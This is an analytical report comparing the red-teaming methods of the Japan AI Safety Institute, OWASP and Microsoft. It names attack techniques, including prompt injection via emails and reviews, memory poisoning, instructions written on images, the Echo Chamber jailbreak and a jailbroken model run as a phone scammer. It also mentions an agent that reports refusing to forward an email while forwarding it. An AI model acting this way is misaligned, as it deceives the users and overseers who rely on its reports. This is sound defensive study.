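The final report rates none of the weaknesses as high-risk and concludes that nothing needs urgent repair. That conclusion depends on some doubtful scoring.

Before the attacks, the team rated both the malicious prompt and the misfiled document as high risks. Both attacks worked, but the final report lowered both ratings to medium without explaining why. For prompt injection, it gave feasibility the lowest score, which the institute reserves for attacks that take rare skill or special access, even though the testers had succeeded with a few lines of ordinary Japanese. With the highest feasibility score, the total would have been 6 out of 6, and the company would have had to act at once.

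The criteria measure how hard the attack is. The argument for the lower score is that harm is less likely because only employees can reach the chatbot, they check its answers before customers see anything, and no other program acts on its output. None of this makes the attack harder. The report also warns that the risk could grow if the company extends the system. A company that connected the chatbot to other software and kept the old score would seriously underestimate the risk.

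The guide is inconsistent about prompt leaking. The report gives it the lowest possible score, 2, which means that the current system needs no action, although the report suggests some remedies. But the new paragraph in the main guide says it is essential to fix this kind of weakness. The report also gives one risk with medium impact and low feasibility a score of 4, when the sum is 3. Both scores count as medium, so the error doesn't change the risk's rating, but companies will use this report as a model.

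They will also copy the sample's omission of how many times the testers tried each attack. The sample lists six attacks as successes and one as a possible success, but a reader cannot tell whether an attack worked every time or once in twenty tries.

### What one trial can establish

The trial shows that a team can complete the process from proposal to final report and produce usable documents. It also supports the advice to change the attacks while testing. Three of the seven successes came from procedures that the testers altered or invented during the test, and one of those was the only sign of prompt leaking.

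The trial cannot show that the Japan AI Safety Institute's method finds more weaknesses than another method would, because nobody tested the same chatbot in a different way. It also does not show how many weaknesses the testers missed. The institute does not claim that the number or range of attacks was sufficient, says that the testers did not always confirm that an attack worked, and does not rule out further weaknesses.

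The results may not carry over to other products either, because this chatbot served trusted employees and only wrote text. A public chatbot has anonymous attackers, and an agent can do damage before anyone reads its output. The testers also did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true, although the company had set a high standard for preventing misinformation. The institute's definition of red teaming covers attacks, so someone else has to test accuracy. The report tells users to watch for invented answers.

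The institute also knew its own guide unusually well, so a trial by a company that had no part in writing it would be a better test of its clarity. The institute's later report on companies' trouble turning its guides into specific tests is probably better evidence of how clear the guide is than the institute's own trial.

### What the attack steps lacked

The Japan AI Safety Institute says it revised the guide because steps 6 to 10, which cover planning and conducting the attacks, require a high level of expertise, and readers needed something more practical. It doesn't say which instructions its testers found difficult, but the new annex has 21 pages on those five steps and nine on steps 1 to 5, which suggests that most of the gaps were in the later steps.

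Much of the detail concerns risk scenarios. The Japan AI Safety Institute turns the brainstorming session into a table and says who should fill in each column. The team must also describe the attackers and victims. In the trial, the possible attackers included an unhappy employee about to leave. Arrows show where a team should return to earlier questions when a discussion turns up something new, so the steps are less linear than the main guide's numbering suggests.

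The annex also distinguishes an attack signature, which is a particular input, from the procedure for where and how to use it. It says there is no fixed procedure for the hardest task, adapting a stock attack to a particular system, and advises testers to keep up with new techniques. A longer guide would not remove the need for an expert in that task.

In the trial, the institute used a different format for its scenario tables from the one in its own main guide's examples. According to the annex, companies may adapt either format. This is sensible, but it gives beginners little help in choosing between them.

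The guide now has three parts. The main guide sets out the principles, the annex explains how to apply them, and the samples show the results in a spreadsheet of scenarios and attacks, a results report and a final report. An executive can read the main guide and leave the annex to the testers. But separate parts can become inconsistent, and these already were on the day of publication. The first part of step 7 is now called "Options for Red Teaming Targets in Developing Attack Scenarios" in the main guide, while the annex still uses the old name, "Investigating major component specifications". The samples are only in Japanese, so readers of the English guide miss the most concrete part of the revision.

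### Images

The other reason for the revision was that large technology companies had begun to offer models that handle images as well as text. Version 1.00 already warned that a forbidden word inside a picture could get past a text filter. In version 1.10, the Japan AI Safety Institute added attacks that alter a picture too slightly for people to notice. An attacker can pair such a picture with an innocent question to get a harmful answer, or tamper with both the picture and the text.

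This material came from a separate study, and none of the successful attacks in the trial used a picture. The new paragraph mentions these attacks but doesn't explain how to build one, how many to try or how to judge the result, so a company whose product processes photographs would still have to design those tests itself.

### What the guide calls provisional

The Japan AI Safety Institute promises to revise the whole guide as technology and international discussion develop. It also marks several passages as likely to date:

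- **The usage patterns.** The ways of using a model that shape the risk scenarios are those "assumed at this point in time", and the institute expects to review them as new ones appear.
- **The main attacks.** The guide concentrates on prompt injection because it is the current trend.
- **Older attacks on AI.** Nobody has yet established whether some attacks on image recognition and similar systems work on language models, but they may become a serious threat.
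- **Defences.** New attacks appear daily, and existing defences may stop working as models gain abilities.
- **Tools.** The guide describes the testing tools that existed when the institute wrote it.
- **The scoring and the samples.** Companies may replace both with their own.

None of these warnings gives a date or an event that would trigger a review. In August 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute still listed version 1.10 as the latest on its page for the guide, and repeated its promise of further revisions.

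### The evaluation guide moves on to agents

The red teaming guide takes its evaluation perspectives from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024). In March 2025 the institute revised both guides within three days of each other, in each case partly because of images. On 7 July 2026 it updated only the evaluation guide, to version 1.20, because agents had become common.

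The Japan AI Safety Institute made these additions:

- A definition of an AI agent system, which must contain at least one language model.
- Agent risks under the existing perspectives, with new test items for six of them. Under security, for example, a company checks whether it can detect that instructions hidden in a tool's data have changed the agent's goal.
- Two new perspectives under the heading "observation and control": autonomous behaviour and interaction with the outside world.
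- The complete agent system as a fourth thing to evaluate, after the data, the model and the complete language model system.
- A section on technical evaluation, which separates checks of the design from tests in a realistic environment. The tests include simulated attacks and trials of whether a person can step in and stop the agent.
- Questions for management about how much freedom an agent should have and who answers for its mistakes.
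- An appendix that classifies agents by autonomy and by their reach into the digital and physical world, and another that lists 16 sources of risk and 27 possible harms.

Under the new perspectives, a company should limit an agent's permissions, notice if somebody tampers with its memory or if it drifts from its goal during a long task, and be able to halt it. If the agent operates machinery, it must not be able to bypass the safety devices. For misinformation and robustness, however, the institute describes extra risks from agents but offers no test items specific to them.

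The additions are based on a review of published work and interviews with experts, not on a trial like the one on the chatbot.

### Out of step

The new evaluation guide still refers readers to the red teaming guide for help with malicious attacks, but the method in the red teaming guide was designed for an earlier kind of product. A company that learns from the evaluation guide that an attacker might corrupt its agent's memory can still use the general approach in the red teaming guide to test for this, but it has to work out the attack scenarios itself.

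The sample report from the trial rates the chatbot under ten perspectives, seven of which concern red teamers. The evaluation guide now has twelve perspectives, and neither guide specifies whether red teamers should cover the two new ones. A team that fills in the old sample will have no rows for them and may not notice the omission. The two guides also take their definitions from different versions of the government's guidelines for business, version 1.0 in the red teaming guide and version 1.2 in the evaluation guide.

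Version 1.10 of the red teaming guide also refers readers to the institute's catalogue "Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems" without naming an edition. *Japan AISI updates AI attack taxonomy ahead of METI liability rules* (2026) reports that the catalogue has since reached its second edition and sorts attacks by whether they occur during training or use. Omitting the edition has the advantage of sending readers to the newest list, but the red teaming guide's own list of attacks remains as it was in March 2025.

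Three months later, the institute's staff were using a longer list of attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) includes attacks that the red teaming guide's chapter on methods does not describe, such as retraining a model to make it misbehave, forcing it to waste time and energy, and Rowhammer, which corrupts data by disturbing a computer's memory chips. It also lists "prompt stealing", which seems close to the guide's "prompt leaking". Testers who use different documents could report the same weakness under different names.

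A company can work around most of this by adding the missing perspectives to its own tables and recording which version of each document it used. That is harder for people who read only English. The evaluation guide's page offers version 1.20 in Japanese, but the only English version it lists is the original from September 2024, which doesn't cover the later work on images or agents.

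## OWASP: a volunteer community's guide, manual and risk lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. It is best known for its Top 10 lists, each ranking the most serious risks in one kind of software. In 2023 volunteers made such a list for applications built on large language models. Their group grew into the GenAI Security Project, which had more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn by September 2026, according to OWASP (2026). The members include developers, researchers, government staff and people from companies that sell AI security products.

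The project's main documents on red teaming are a guide from January 2025 and a manual from the summer of 2026. OWASP's guide began as an appeal for help, whereas the Japanese institute planned its guide around a fixed procedure and then tried it out.

### How the volunteers wrote the guide

In June 2024 two volunteers, Sankar and Dunn (2024), proposed the project in *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, calling the red teaming of generative AI "still a black art". The new guide would show companies how to test for the risks listed in the Top 10.

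The proposal went through three versions in a week, and its revision notes give the reason for each change. The second version, on 10 June, had a sharper focus after comments from three colleagues. The third, on 14 June, added detail, mainly from John Sotiropoulos, who worked on aligning OWASP's guidance with other standards. He pointed out that looking for vulnerabilities differs from evaluating a model's answers, because new vulnerabilities will appear however much engineers improve the model. He also doubted the value of a planned table matching OWASP's risks to other organisations' frameworks, because few people use such tables apart from those who compile compliance documents or vendor reports. Sankar and Dunn left his objection in the text, directly below the plan for the table.

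Writing began in September. According to the working group's slides, *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024), contributors were to send in whatever they thought necessary without worrying about wording, overlap or relevance, and the coordinator would merge the submissions. An adviser who signed only as Steve urged the group to keep the first version short, because others were working on the same subject and a late guide would be of little use.

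In mid-November the group planned to release a draft in December, take public comments until 31 January and publish on 12 March. But version 1.0 is dated 23 January 2025, a week before comments were due to close. In its announcement, OWASP asked readers to point out gaps and redundant sections.

The haste shows in the checklists. In three places, OWASP tells testers to try to get around rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send. Some entries, such as "Evaluating unknown vulnerabilities", give a tester nothing to do. OWASP calls the guide an introductory primer and says it lists techniques without the worked examples a full methodology would need.

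### One chatbot at four levels

The guide's main idea is to test an AI system at four levels: model, implementation, system and runtime. A good example is a version of the hotel's assistant that runs on a rented model and can cancel bookings and pay refunds itself.

At the **model** level, testers examine the model on its own for bias, abusive language, leaked training data and jailbreaks. They also check where the model came from and whether its files contain malware. Most automated tools work best at this level, because they can send thousands of prompts to a model without knowing anything about the business. The hotel might learn that the model becomes rude when a guest provokes it, or gives worse advice to guests with foreign names. It would learn nothing about refunds, because the model is tested without a booking system. It would also have to rely on what the supplier says about the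 training data.

The **implementation** level covers what the hotel has put around the model: the system prompt, the filters, the document store and the limits on each tool. Testers might ask in another language for a forbidden refund, or plant a false cancellation policy among the documents. A model that refused every standard jailbreak might still follow the false policy and issue a refund. Testers who look only at prompts, filters and documents could miss faults in ordinary software, such as a booking server that lets one guest cancel another's room because it doesn't check who owns the booking.

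They should find it at the **system** level, where they attack the servers, the outside software and the connections between them. They also check whether someone could run up a huge bill by sending the assistant expensive requests, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". The hotel could pass all these tests and still lose money if its receptionists approve every refund the assistant recommends and never read the requests themselves.

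That belongs to the **runtime** level, which concerns people, business processes and other AI systems. Testers check whether staff trust the assistant too much, whether a wrong answer spreads into other systems, and whether the hotel can trace a refund back to the message that caused it. These tests are slow and involve real employees, so the team can run only a few. They will probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, which an automated test of the model might catch.

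Some weaknesses are visible only if testers compare the model's behaviour with that of the whole system. In one of OWASP's examples, the model writes a link to an image, and an attacker can arrange for the link's address to contain a guest's private data. A chat window that loads images automatically will then send the data to the attacker. A tester looking at the model alone sees an odd link, but has to look at the whole system to see the data leave. OWASP recommends both controlling what the model writes and cleaning up addresses before the chat window loads them.

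The hotel could test in stages, starting with the model when choosing a supplier, then the implementation and system before launch, and the runtime once staff and guests are using the assistant. Attacks that work on the model become test cases for the later levels. Some tests don't need the model at all. For instance, testers can check an output filter more quickly by giving it forbidden text they wrote themselves than by trying to get the same text from a model that may refuse.

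### The manual's eight phases

The group had hoped to publish a second version of the guide in July 2025. About a year later, OWASP released the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* instead. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes it as practical guidance built on eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explains what happens in each phase.

| Phase | What the testers do | What they have at the end |
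|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Set objectives and assemble a team with the right skills | Agreed aims and rules of engagement |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Study the target's design, behaviour and defences | A profile of the target, perhaps including the model family |
| 3. Surface mapping | Chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, then compare it with lists of known threats | A map and a concrete test plan |
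| 4. Exploitation | Attack through prompts, documents, training data, images, audio or code | Presumably, a record of the attacks that worked |
| 5. Persistence and escalation | See whether an attack outlasts the conversation or leads to forbidden actions | Presumably, evidence of how far an attacker could go |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | Work out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage spreads | A severity rating for each finding |
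| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them | Reports for executives, engineers and compliance staff |
| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | Turn successful attacks into defences | Detection rules and automatic tests |

A team can use the guide's four levels to decide where to look. The phases give the order of work, which a beginner facing several hundred checklist entries needs to know.

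Most of the phases have some counterpart in the guide. For example, OWASP had already recommended reconnaissance in 2025 and listed corruption of an agent's memory as something to test. The manual makes persistence a separate phase. This matters for the hotel if its assistant remembers past conversations, because an instruction that one guest plants on Monday could affect other guests all week. A tester who starts a new conversation for every attack would miss this.

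Phase 8 is the other important addition. For each successful attack, the team writes something that will help the hotel's security staff detect it in future. The team also adds the attack to the tests that run automatically whenever engineers change the software, so the hotel can find out the same day if an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. The Japanese procedure also includes checking repairs, but after the red team has disbanded.

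The manual also calls for more precise scoring. Besides attack success rate, the measures include recall (the share of real attacks that a detector catches), the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags) and pass@k, which usually means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In 2025 OWASP suggested repeating each prompt, and gave the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. If an attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is only 54 per cent for 15 attempts. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack work. Readers can do this calculation themselves if the report gives *k*.

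The manual no longer uses the four levels as its framework, and may pay less attention to people as a result. NeuralTrust describes no test of whether employees trust the system too much, which is a runtime task in the guide. The manual seems to follow the attacker's progress through a system, which makes it easy to overlook employees, such as a receptionist who approves every refund. The guide's runtime checklist would still be useful to a team using the manual.

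It should also expect changes. The manual carried the number 1.0 when it came out, but OWASP was still collecting public comments on it.

### From lists to tests

Attacks change much faster than a guide's method, so OWASP keeps much of its information about risks in separate lists, which testers can consult in phase 3. For the hotel, they would first draw the assistant, the document store, the review site and the booking system. Then they would go through the lists, mark where each risk could arise, and turn each mark into a test. For example, they would mark prompt injection at the reviews and excessive agency at the refund tool.

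The best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the risks' old and new rankings.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | None |
| 3 | Excessive agency: the system has more powers than its job requires | 6 | Up 3 |
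| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption: users can run up huge costs or exhaust the system | 10 | Up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Down 1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the search behind RAG | 8 | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling: other software trusts the model's output too readily | 5 | Down 5 |

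OWASP also changed the scope of some entries. Hidden context exposure now includes tool descriptions and retrieved documents that the model receives but the user doesn't see. Improper output handling fell furthest in the ranking even though OWASP widened it, so its lower rank doesn't mean the danger has shrunk.

### Votes and incidents

OWASP based earlier editions of the list on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that automatic classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of the records to sort them by risk. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the final score and the incidents one quarter, because OWASP feared that one unusual year of data might otherwise overturn the judgement of hundreds of experts.

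The two sources differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident data. It rose only two places, but the incident data support treating it more seriously than the voters did. The hotel assistant's wrong answer to a guest with a nut allergy is an example of misinformation.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only incident data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database.

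That may be true, but one could say the same about any risk that companies spend money on, and a low count would also fit an exaggerated risk. To tell which explanation is right, OWASP would need to compare companies with strong defences to companies without them. The count may also be too low, because victims may never notice an injection and companies that do may keep quiet.

OWASP presumably used the size of each risk's vote as well as its rank, because a weighted average of the ranks alone would not have kept prompt injection first. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, so it would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked nearly the same in both, would have scored about 2 and taken first place.

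Even with these doubts, the new method improves on earlier editions, which did not check expert opinion against incidents. When the two don't match, a tester now has a reason to look more closely.

The 2026 list also changes what a red team should try to find out. OWASP now advises companies to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Testers at the hotel could start with a model that already obeys the attacker and see how much money it can refund. This would be faster than searching for a jailbreak, and the result would still hold after someone discovered a new jailbreak.

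Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, does not accept the emphasis on limiting AI. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs a lot of freedom to find and repair its own faults. That is a reason for the hotel to let an assistant report problems and suggest repairs, but it hardly justifies letting it pay unlimited refunds.

### The agent list and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 list of risks for AI agents. More than 100 industry experts worked on it, and the first edition came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents.

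The LLM list covers a model that serves as one component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that acts. The LLM list applies when the hotel's assistant summarises a review that contains hidden instructions, and the agent list also applies if the assistant follows them and cancels a stranger's room. OWASP says neither list is complete without the other, and a team that used only one could miss part of this attack.

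MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that people have used against AI systems in real attacks or research demonstrations. Sankar and Dunn note that ATLAS builds on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both catalogues group techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in or stealing data.

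ATLAS is therefore more useful for planning a sequence of attack steps. The hotel's testers learn from the Top 10 that they should try prompt injection. They can then use ATLAS to work out how an attacker might study the assistant before the injection and extract the guests' addresses after it. ATLAS doesn't rank its techniques, so the testers still have to decide which ones matter to a hotel.

In the 2025 guide, OWASP recommends ATLAS as a starting point for threat modelling, alongside guidance from NIST and a general scheme for software threats called STRIDE. It warns that STRIDE leaves out many social harms, such as bias.

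Despite Sotiropoulos's doubts, OWASP later matched its risks to other frameworks. An appendix to the 2026 Top 10 links every entry to nine of them, including ATLAS, and gives the version of each. The version numbers help a tester reading an old report see which edition of a catalogue the report used.

### Testing only what is listed

A list makes testers less likely to forget a common attack, and it gives different teams the same names for the same weaknesses. But testers may also treat the list as the whole test. If the hotel had only had time in 2025 to test the first five entries in the Top 10, it would have covered improper output handling, which was fifth, and skipped excessive agency, which was sixth. It would therefore have left out the refund tool, probably the most dangerous part of its assistant. A year later, OWASP ranked excessive agency third and output handling last.

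Real attackers can use methods that aren't on the list. OWASP describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of them relied on loose permissions that let the assistant's search function find sensitive data, not on a weakness in the model. A team could have tried every jailbreak on a list without discovering the problem with these permissions.

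Lists also lag behind events, because an attack has to happen, somebody has to report it, and the volunteers have to agree on where it belongs. Adding incident data makes the ranking more accurate about past attacks, but the data doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried.

The manual offers some protection against gaps in the lists, because testers map the system before they compare it with them. If part of the map matches no entry, testers know they have to invent a test for it. The guide's automated tools can't do this for them. OWASP points out that a model may pass most of a tool's tests and still fail others, or may fail tests only because they were designed for a different kind of model. A sensible team would reserve part of its time for attacks that aren't on any list, and state in its report how much time it reserved.

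### Choosing a vendor

OWASP has published a separate document, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, for the many companies that will hire outsiders or buy a tool. OWASP describes it as a practical guide to assessing both red teaming services and automated products.

The 2025 guide already suggests several questions for a buyer. Most tools examine a model alone or through a web connection, so the hotel should ask whether a product can test its booking system and document store. Tools vary widely in how well they recognise a successful attack, so somebody has to check the results by hand, and the hotel should ask who will do it. It should also ask how often the vendor repeats each attack and whether the attacks change in response to the assistant's answers. A vendor that offers only a score on the Top 10 is selling the narrow kind of test described above.

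OWASP also publishes a survey of the products on the market and, since September 2026, an interactive directory. It helps buyers find and judge vendors, and it also takes money from vendors.

### Who pays and who writes

When it promoted the 2026 Top 10, OWASP announced four new sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. The announcement included praise from executives at five security companies. Wilson, the list's founder, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which also sells security software.

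Vendors also help write the material. The manual's appendix features Echo Chamber, a jailbreak that NeuralTrust developed, in which the attacker gets a model to refer back to its own earlier answers until its safety filters weaken. The inclusion is good advertising for NeuralTrust, which sells protection for AI systems and publicised its contribution in a press release.

OWASP has good reasons to let vendors contribute, since they see attacks on many customers and a volunteer project without them would lose much of its expertise. NeuralTrust's technique may well deserve its place, since the company says it has documented the technique's use against leading models. OWASP publishes its work openly, and the guide's licence allows anyone to adapt it, so a critic can produce a version without the parts that seem to favour a vendor.

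No public evidence shows that a sponsor has changed a ranking or had a rival's method removed. But people who sell filters against prompt injection have a reason to rank prompt injection first, and the vote makes up three quarters of the score. They may sincerely believe it belongs there, since they work on it every day. Still, OWASP's main advice in 2026 doesn't particularly favour them, because the hotel doesn't have to buy anything to limit what a fooled assistant can refund.

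The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project on AI security, credits 83 contributors from 25 countries and names many of their employers. It would help if OWASP also broke down the Top 10 vote by type of employer, so that readers could see whether security vendors rank the risks differently from the organizations that need protection.

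## Microsoft: a method drawn from testing more than 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. In January 2025 the team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which contains a scheme for describing attacks, eight lessons and five case studies. The paper is valuable because the team tests AI products for a living, but a company can't follow it from start to finish because it has no sequence of steps like the Japanese institute's fifteen or OWASP's eight phases.

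### How the work grew

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 per cent of the products were apps and features, 24 per cent were models, 16 per cent were plug-ins and 15 per cent were copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). So about three quarters were systems built around a model.

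In 2021 the testers mostly looked for ordinary security faults in applications. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and its products began to connect language models to search engines, databases and tools. The team spent a growing share of its operations on harmful content but kept looking for stolen data and leaked passwords.

The pace has also risen, from 67 operations in 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The published counts don't quite agree. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper about the team's testing software, mentions more than 100 operations at about the time the team elsewhere counted just over 80. The higher figure may be a count of products.

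### Five parts of an attack

The team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. "Techniques" is short for the security term "tactics, techniques and procedures". A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method, such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. The testers take tactic and technique names from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues where they can.

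The first example below is the team's own illustration of the scheme, and the second is one of its case studies.

| Part | A scammer attacks an email assistant | A distressed person talks to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | A scammer | A user who is depressed or thinking of self-harm |
| Techniques | The scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to show the user a malicious link | The user has none; testers hold long conversations in the way such a person might |
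| Weakness | The model has trouble telling its operator's instructions from the text of an email | The model's safety training did not prepare it for such a person |
| Impact | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware | The user's mental health may get worse |

### A user who attacks nobody

The team designed the scheme to cover people with no hostile intent, and the distressed user fits it, though there is very little to list under "techniques". A tester who takes the attacker's perspective picks a goal and looks for a way past the safeguards, but the distressed user has no such goal. To find this case, a tester has to ask who uses the product and what state they may be in.

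Rare failures matter with attackers because an attacker can repeat an attack until it works, but they also matter with ordinary users, who aren't trying to make the chatbot fail, because there are so many of these users. If one conversation in 10,000 with a distressed person goes badly, the testers will probably never see it, yet a chatbot that has a million such conversations a year will have about 100 bad ones. The remedies also differ, because refusing to help a scammer does little harm, while refusing to talk to somebody who has just mentioned suicide could do the harm that the testers were worried about.

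The red team thinks the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it than when an attacker does. It also criticizes most safety research for assuming a hostile user. Yet Microsoft's documentation for its AI Red Teaming Agent, a product based on the team's software, defines AI red teaming as simulating "an adversarial user who is trying to cause your AI system to misbehave". A customer who followed that definition would test how the system responds to a scammer but not how it responds to a distressed user.

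Another case study is even harder to call an attack. The testers checked an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This small experiment with fixed prompts looks a lot like a benchmark, although one of the eight lessons is that red teaming isn't benchmarking.

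The Japanese institute would leave such cases to general safety evaluation. The argument for giving them to a red team is that somebody has to imagine a situation before anyone can measure it, and red teamers are practised at imagining how things go wrong. A guide meant to cover these cases should include ordinary users in its definition of red teaming, because advice to think like an attacker won't lead testers to examples like the secretary and the boss.

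### What the lessons ask of a guide

**The team starts from what the system can do and where people use it.** Impact comes last in the scheme, but the team begins its planning there, deciding what harm could happen and then working backwards to the ways of causing it. A small model may not understand a request encoded in a form such as base64, which turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols, so testers can skip attacks that use such encodings. When the team tested Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models, the larger versions followed instructions better, which made them more useful but possibly also easier to jailbreak. The setting matters as much as the model, since the same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records.

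Microsoft's team recommends trying simple attacks first, and on the whole system. Many researchers attack a model by using its internal numbers to calculate gradients, which show which changes to the input will push it towards a forbidden answer. Few real attackers can do this, because companies seldom give customers access to those numbers. The team found that basic methods often work as well or better.

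In one case study, the testers tried a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. The developers' safety training had focused on typed text. This case supports the advice in both the Japanese guide and OWASP's to test with images.

In another case study, the testers found a flaw in the software around the model. An application that processed videos with generative AI used an old version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file and use the server to reach the company's internal resources. A team that only typed prompts would have missed this, which is why one of the eight lessons is that language models add new security risks while the old ones remain.

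**Red teaming differs from benchmarking.** A benchmark can only measure a harm that somebody has already defined. In the remaining case study, the testers examined whether a leading language model could run a telephone scam. They jailbroke it with a prompt stating that nobody would be harmed, described some methods of persuasion to it, and connected it to speech-to-text software and a natural-sounding text-to-speech voice. This produced an automatic scammer that could hold a conversation. The team showed that someone could build such a system but did not measure how many people it would fool, which would take a different kind of study and perhaps eventually a benchmark.

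**Automation allows broader testing.** It lets testers run an attack enough times to estimate how often it works. The team says that because of automation, it no longer tests entirely by hand.

**Red teaming still needs human judgement.** An AI judge can recognise hate speech fairly well, but it is less reliable on medicine or chemical weapons, where testers need experts. They also need people who know other languages and cultures. The team tested a Phi-3.5 model in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well even though the safety training had been in English. This is encouraging, but all three languages are widely spoken, so the result may not hold for less common ones. Judging a reply to a grieving user takes emotional intelligence, and people may reasonably disagree about it. The team adds that testers see a lot of disturbing material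 and need to be able to stop and get mental health support, which guides tend to leave out.

**The team expects never to finish.** It cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The team therefore aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Developers do this through repeated "break-fix" cycles, in which red teamers attack the system and engineers repair it. The team hopes that prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, a common software fault of the early 2000s that engineers have largely contained but not eliminated. Raising the cost of an attack works best against thieves, because someone who attacks out of spite may be willing to spend far more than the attack could earn.

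### What PyRIT automates

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, started in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, according to Microsoft (2024), which then released it as free software. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe six components, which work together roughly as follows:

1. A **dataset** supplies prompts, or templates of known jailbreaks with a gap for the request.
2. **Converters** change the prompt, for example by translating it, encoding it or putting it into a picture.
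3. A **target** component delivers it to the model or application.
4. A **scorer** judges the reply. It can be a simple rule or another AI model.
5. **Memory** records the original prompt, the converted version and the reply.
6. An **orchestrator** runs the whole attack. In a long conversation, it has an attacking model write each new message in response to the last reply.

The team used PyRIT on Phi-3 before Microsoft released the models. Over six weeks, it sent candidate versions more than a thousand prompts to test for 15 kinds of harm. It imagined two attackers, one with little skill who simply asked for harmful content and one who knew public jailbreaks and common encodings. PyRIT automated most of the testing, but people conducted the more skilled attacker's long conversations by hand. After several break-fix rounds, the text models gave fewer harmful answers in every category. The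 improvement may look larger than it was if the engineers trained the models on prompts much like the ones in the test.

A second trial used PyRIT to play Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password at ten levels of difficulty. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and got through the first four levels. The transcripts also show why people should check the scorer. In one, the password was "COCOLOCO" and the chatbot gave "COLOLOCO", but the scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the reply contained a password, not whether the password was correct. Microsoft reports that its researchers have since found serious weaknesses in common red teaming measures and in AI judges.

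PyRIT works less well for testing agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), written with the OWASP AI Exchange, found that PyRIT can evaluate an agent's written replies but cannot by itself monitor its actions. If an email assistant says it refused to forward a message but forwards it anyway, PyRIT can score the refusal but won't detect the forwarding. It also doesn't track an agent's internal state or test several agents working together. Reports need extra work, and many models refuse to write attacks, so an expert has to find one that will write them well. The Alliance considers PyRIT helpful for skilled testers but difficult for beginners.

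### How far the evidence goes

The eight lessons rest entirely on Microsoft's account of its own work. The team chose five case studies from more than 80 operations and did not name the products. It also did not report how many weaknesses it found, what the tests cost or how many faults the company repaired. Feffer and colleagues found much the same gaps in earlier exercises.

The picture with writing on it is enough to prove that a person can break a model without computing gradients, but to show that simple attacks often do as well as complicated ones, the team would have to report how many of each it tried. Testers with a deadline begin with the easy attacks and may stop once one works, which would make easy attacks look better than they are. The team also didn't compare similar tests with and without PyRIT, so its claim that automation finds more is plausible but unmeasured.

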